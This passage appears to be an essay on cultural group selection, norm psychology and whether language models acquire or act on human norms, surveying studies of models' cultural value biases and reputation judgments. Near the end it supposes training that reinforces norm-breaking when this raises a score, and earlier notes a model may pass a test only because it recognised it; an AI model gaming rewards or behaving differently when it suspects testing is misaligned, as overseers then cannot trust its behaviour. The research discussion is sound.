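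This theory, called cultural group selection, has critics. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker doubt that culture has the properties it would need to evolve by selection. Laurent Lehmann and colleagues published models in 2008 in which one form of cultural transmission made altruism less likely to evolve. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that people evolved to help relatives and long-term partners in small bands, and now help strangers by mistake. Henrich replies that people in small societies also met strangers, and that other primates do not start cooperating with everyone when zookeepers put them in large groups.

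The disagreement affects whether we should expect text to contain the causes of cooperation. If competition between groups shaped cooperative norms, much of what makes people cooperate is cultural, and people could have written it down. If cooperation with strangers is instead a by-product of instincts towards family and friends, text may describe cooperative behaviour without containing its cause.

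### Norm psychology

*Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality* (Chudek and Henrich, 2011) defines norms as learned standards of behaviour that a community shares and enforces. It proposes that living with norms for many generations favoured genes for a "norm psychology", a set of mental mechanisms for recognising, remembering and following norms, and for reacting to breaches.

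Some of these mechanisms are emotional. Shame and guilt lead people to avoid breaches or make amends, and pride rewards them for meeting the group's ideals. People also internalise norms, so they come to want to follow them even when nobody would punish a breach. Chudek and Henrich cite brain-imaging studies in which cooperating and punishing in line with local norms activated the same reward circuits as receiving money. Young children can infer a rule from seeing an action once, and then object when someone else does it differently.

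These mechanisms do not favour kindness as such. Chudek and Henrich point out that most possible norms are not cooperative, and that communities have enforced harmful ones, such as binding infants' heads to reshape their skulls. In a mathematical model, *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* finds that norm psychology can evolve through selection between groups if either the group has norms that prescribe punishment or people follow norms about what others commonly do.

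Some psychologists doubt that people inherit mechanisms specifically for norms, and think children may build them from general learning abilities. If so, there is less reason to rule out a machine acquiring similar mechanisms, though it would still need experiences comparable to a child's.

### Many groups in one model

Suppose guests in the north of a country wait for the oldest person to start eating, while guests in the south start at once. A northern child learns one rule, gets scolded for breaking it and later feels embarrassed when a visitor breaks it. A language model trained on text from both regions learns both rules and can write a guest who is polite by either one, because the probabilities it assigns to words depend on context.

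A language model also has to learn how people break the rules. When a novel describes a northern guest who grabs the first potato, the model lowers its loss by predicting both the rudeness and the family's annoyance. Breaches may be more common in text than in life, because few people write that a guest waited as expected. A model can still infer the norm from how other characters react, but its training does not penalise it for portraying the rude guest convincingly.

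In the last row of the table of cooperating groups, each group has a clear norm, but a model that could not tell which group a text came from would predict cooperation half the time, as it would in the first row, where neither group has a clear norm. With enough context to identify the group, the model could reproduce both norms and switch between them within a conversation.

### Knowing, voicing and being moved by a norm

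A person can know a norm without supporting it, and can support it in public without following it in private, as happens under normative influence. The same distinctions apply to models, but knowing, supporting and following a norm each require different evidence.

| Relation to the norm | Evidence in a person | Evidence in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing it | Predicts which new cases the group will condemn | Its predictions match surveys of the group |
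| Voicing it | Recommends it to others | Recommends it when a user asks for advice and names no group |
| Being moved by it | Keeps it when a breach would pay and nobody would find out | Keeps it in a task where a breach would score higher, the prompt does not mention the norm and nothing suggests a test |

A model is moved by a norm, in this sense, if the norm affects what it does when other pressures favour a breach, whether or not the model feels guilt. One refusal is weak evidence of this, because the model may have recognised a familiar test. The evidence would be more convincing if the model followed the norm across many unfamiliar tasks, gave up some reward to do so, and stopped following it when researchers disabled its internal representation of the norm.

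Models' stated values seem to be a poor guide to their behaviour. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with how they completed descriptions of situations. The median correlation was only 0.04. In another study it cites, the correlation between models' stated values and their behaviour in a donation task was below 0.3. Yet most research on language models' norms tests only which norms they know or state.

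### Whose norms models voice by default

In the best-known early study, *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave an OpenAI GPT model the questions of the World Values Survey, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least similar to those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 nations with data on cultural distance, the more a nation's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people (*r* = −0.70).

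The resemblance extended beyond opinions to how the model grouped things. When people are asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" belong together, some pair hair with beard because they are the same kind of thing, and others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. On 20 such questions, the model answered much like people in the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden, who tend to pair things by category. Atari and colleagues think the training text is the most likely cause, because people in rich Western countries write so much of what is online. But post-training may also have contributed, since the model they tested had already been through it.

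Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, also found that five GPT models expressed values resembling those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries by default. They then told the models to answer as an average person from a particular country. For GPT-4o, this reduced the average distance between its answers and the country's actual position on a map of cultural values from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, so the model could match Jordanian values much more closely than it did by default. But the distance from Finland, whose values the default answers had closely matched, rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

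Knowledge of other groups' norms can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o predicted how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about morality. Compared with the answers of 90,802 people, the predictions overestimated how much Westerners care about moral matters and underestimated how much people care in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Using local languages did not remove the pattern. These models are old, and the respondents may not represent their countries well because they answered online.

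Advice from more recent models still tends to favor individualist norms. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to advise users from ten countries on ten dilemmas, on topics such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, it was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the same countries. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria, while advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. Advice about whether to challenge a manager was slightly more deferential than the survey answers.

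The size of these gaps depends on treating ratings of advice and rescaled survey answers as if they were on the same scale, which is doubtful. A counsellor may tell people to make their own choice without sharing the values behind that choice. Jeripity Venkata thinks the result for Japan reflects outdated stereotypes in the training text. But Japan had the most individualist survey score of the ten countries and Nigeria had the least, so advice that varied too little between countries would produce the same pattern.

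For their benchmark, Didenko and colleagues asked 20 models to choose between two legitimate courses of action. They varied the topic and the model's role and, for some models, the language and temperature. Scores could shift by more than 20% of the scale, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. This suggests that such scores are more reliable for comparing how traditional models are than for measuring how traditional any one model is.

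Developers' choices after pretraining probably explain part of these defaults. Tao and colleagues suspect that human feedback made GPT-3.5 more secular than GPT-3. *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, an article in The Decoder, describes a large study that found training models to be helpful made them worse at simulating people. The researchers recommend using pretrained models, or models trained specifically for simulation.

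### How models judge people who refuse to help

Many people cooperate because they want a good reputation, so a community's cooperation depends partly on how it judges those who help and those who refuse. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of someone helping or refusing to help another person. They told the model whether it already considered the other person good or bad, and asked it to judge the potential helper.

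All the models except Llama 2 7B generally agreed that it is good to help a good person and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about how to treat bad people. Theorists have named the four rules that fit the shared judgments about good people, and Pires and colleagues simulated how much people would cooperate under each rule if everyone used it. In the simulation, the person helped gained five times what the helper gave up, everyone agreed about everyone's reputation, and people tended to imitate whoever was doing well.

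| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing, and newer and larger ones tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. However, when people formed their own opinions of each other and could disagree, cooperation under Llama's norm fell almost to zero, while norms close to image score held up better. A norm that works well in a small community where everyone hears the same gossip may therefore fail in a larger one where people hear different things.

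When Pires and colleagues told models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image score, which is a good choice when reputations are private but a poor one when they are public. So the models had not found a rule that suits every society, and theorists have not found one either. The experiment also tested only what the models said, since none of them had to help anyone or give something up to punish a person who refused to help.

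If millions of people took moral advice from one model, their communities' norms might become more alike. Cultural group selection depends on competing groups having different norms, so this would leave it less variation to act on, even if the advice was good.

### Whether human text passes on human decency

Some alignment researchers expect a model trained on human text to learn a good deal of human decency. In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that moral judgements are so common in text, and so easy to learn compared with dangerous abilities, that a model will learn them early in training. Cultural group selection can strengthen this argument. If centuries of competition between groups favoured norms that let strangers cooperate, those norms are now in people's writing, and a model can learn them without repeating that history. An immigrant can likewise learn a country's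 manners without living through the events that produced them.

This argument's weakest assumption is that selection favoured decency. Competition between groups favours whatever helps a group win. Henrich's examples of beliefs that could spread through war include heroism and economic cooperation, but also the villainy of foreigners. Human text therefore passes on hostility to outsiders along with fairness to neighbours. Defenders of Belrose and Pope's view can reply that the text also includes criticism of that hostility, and that developers can use preference training to favour the better norms. This is plausible, but it means that whether the model learns decent norms depends on the developers as well as the text.

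The other side holds that people keep norms because of social motives, and that learning to predict text does not instill those motives. Byrnes's contrast between motivated human imitation and pretraining supports this view, as does a warning about simulating people that appears on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book. Norm psychology makes this view more precise. A child who breaks a rule meets disapproval and learns to feel ashamed, but a model that correctly predicts a breach gets a lower loss. The model can describe shame accurately without having anything that restrains it as shame restrains a person.

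In 2024, Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a theory of appropriateness that makes people and language models look more alike. They suggest that people often decide what to do by asking, in effect, what a person like them does in a situation like this, and completing the pattern. If so, prediction is part of how people follow norms, and a model that has learned the pattern may have more than a description of it. But the theory also gives an important role to sanctions, since communities maintain norms by approving of some behaviour and disapproving of other behaviour. And because what is appropriate differs between a family, an office and a comedy club, there may be no single standard of human decency for a model to learn.

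Those who expect models to learn decency from text can argue that behaviour matters more than motives. Someone who is never tempted to steal and someone who resists the temptation can both be trusted alone in a shop. Post-training can also take the place of social disapproval by rewarding some answers over others. The strongest reply is that similar behaviour in ordinary situations does not guarantee similar behaviour in unusual ones. Almost everyone who wrote the training text could be punished by somebody, and rulers who could not be punished have often behaved badly. Further training that rewards results may also reinforce breaking norms when this raises the score, and a model without social motives may have little to counteract this.

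As the sceptics argue, a low prediction loss is no evidence that a norm influences a model's behaviour, but pretraining may still give norms such influence. Researchers could test this by training a model on text that mentions an established norm, such as returning lost property, exactly as often as an arbitrary invented rule. They could then give the model tasks that reward breaking either one, and slowly raise the reward. If the model started breaking both at the same level of reward, it would have learned them only as frequent statements. If it kept following the established norm at higher rewards, the rest of human text would have given that norm influence beyond what its frequency explains. Repeating the test after post-training would show how much the developers had added to that influence.
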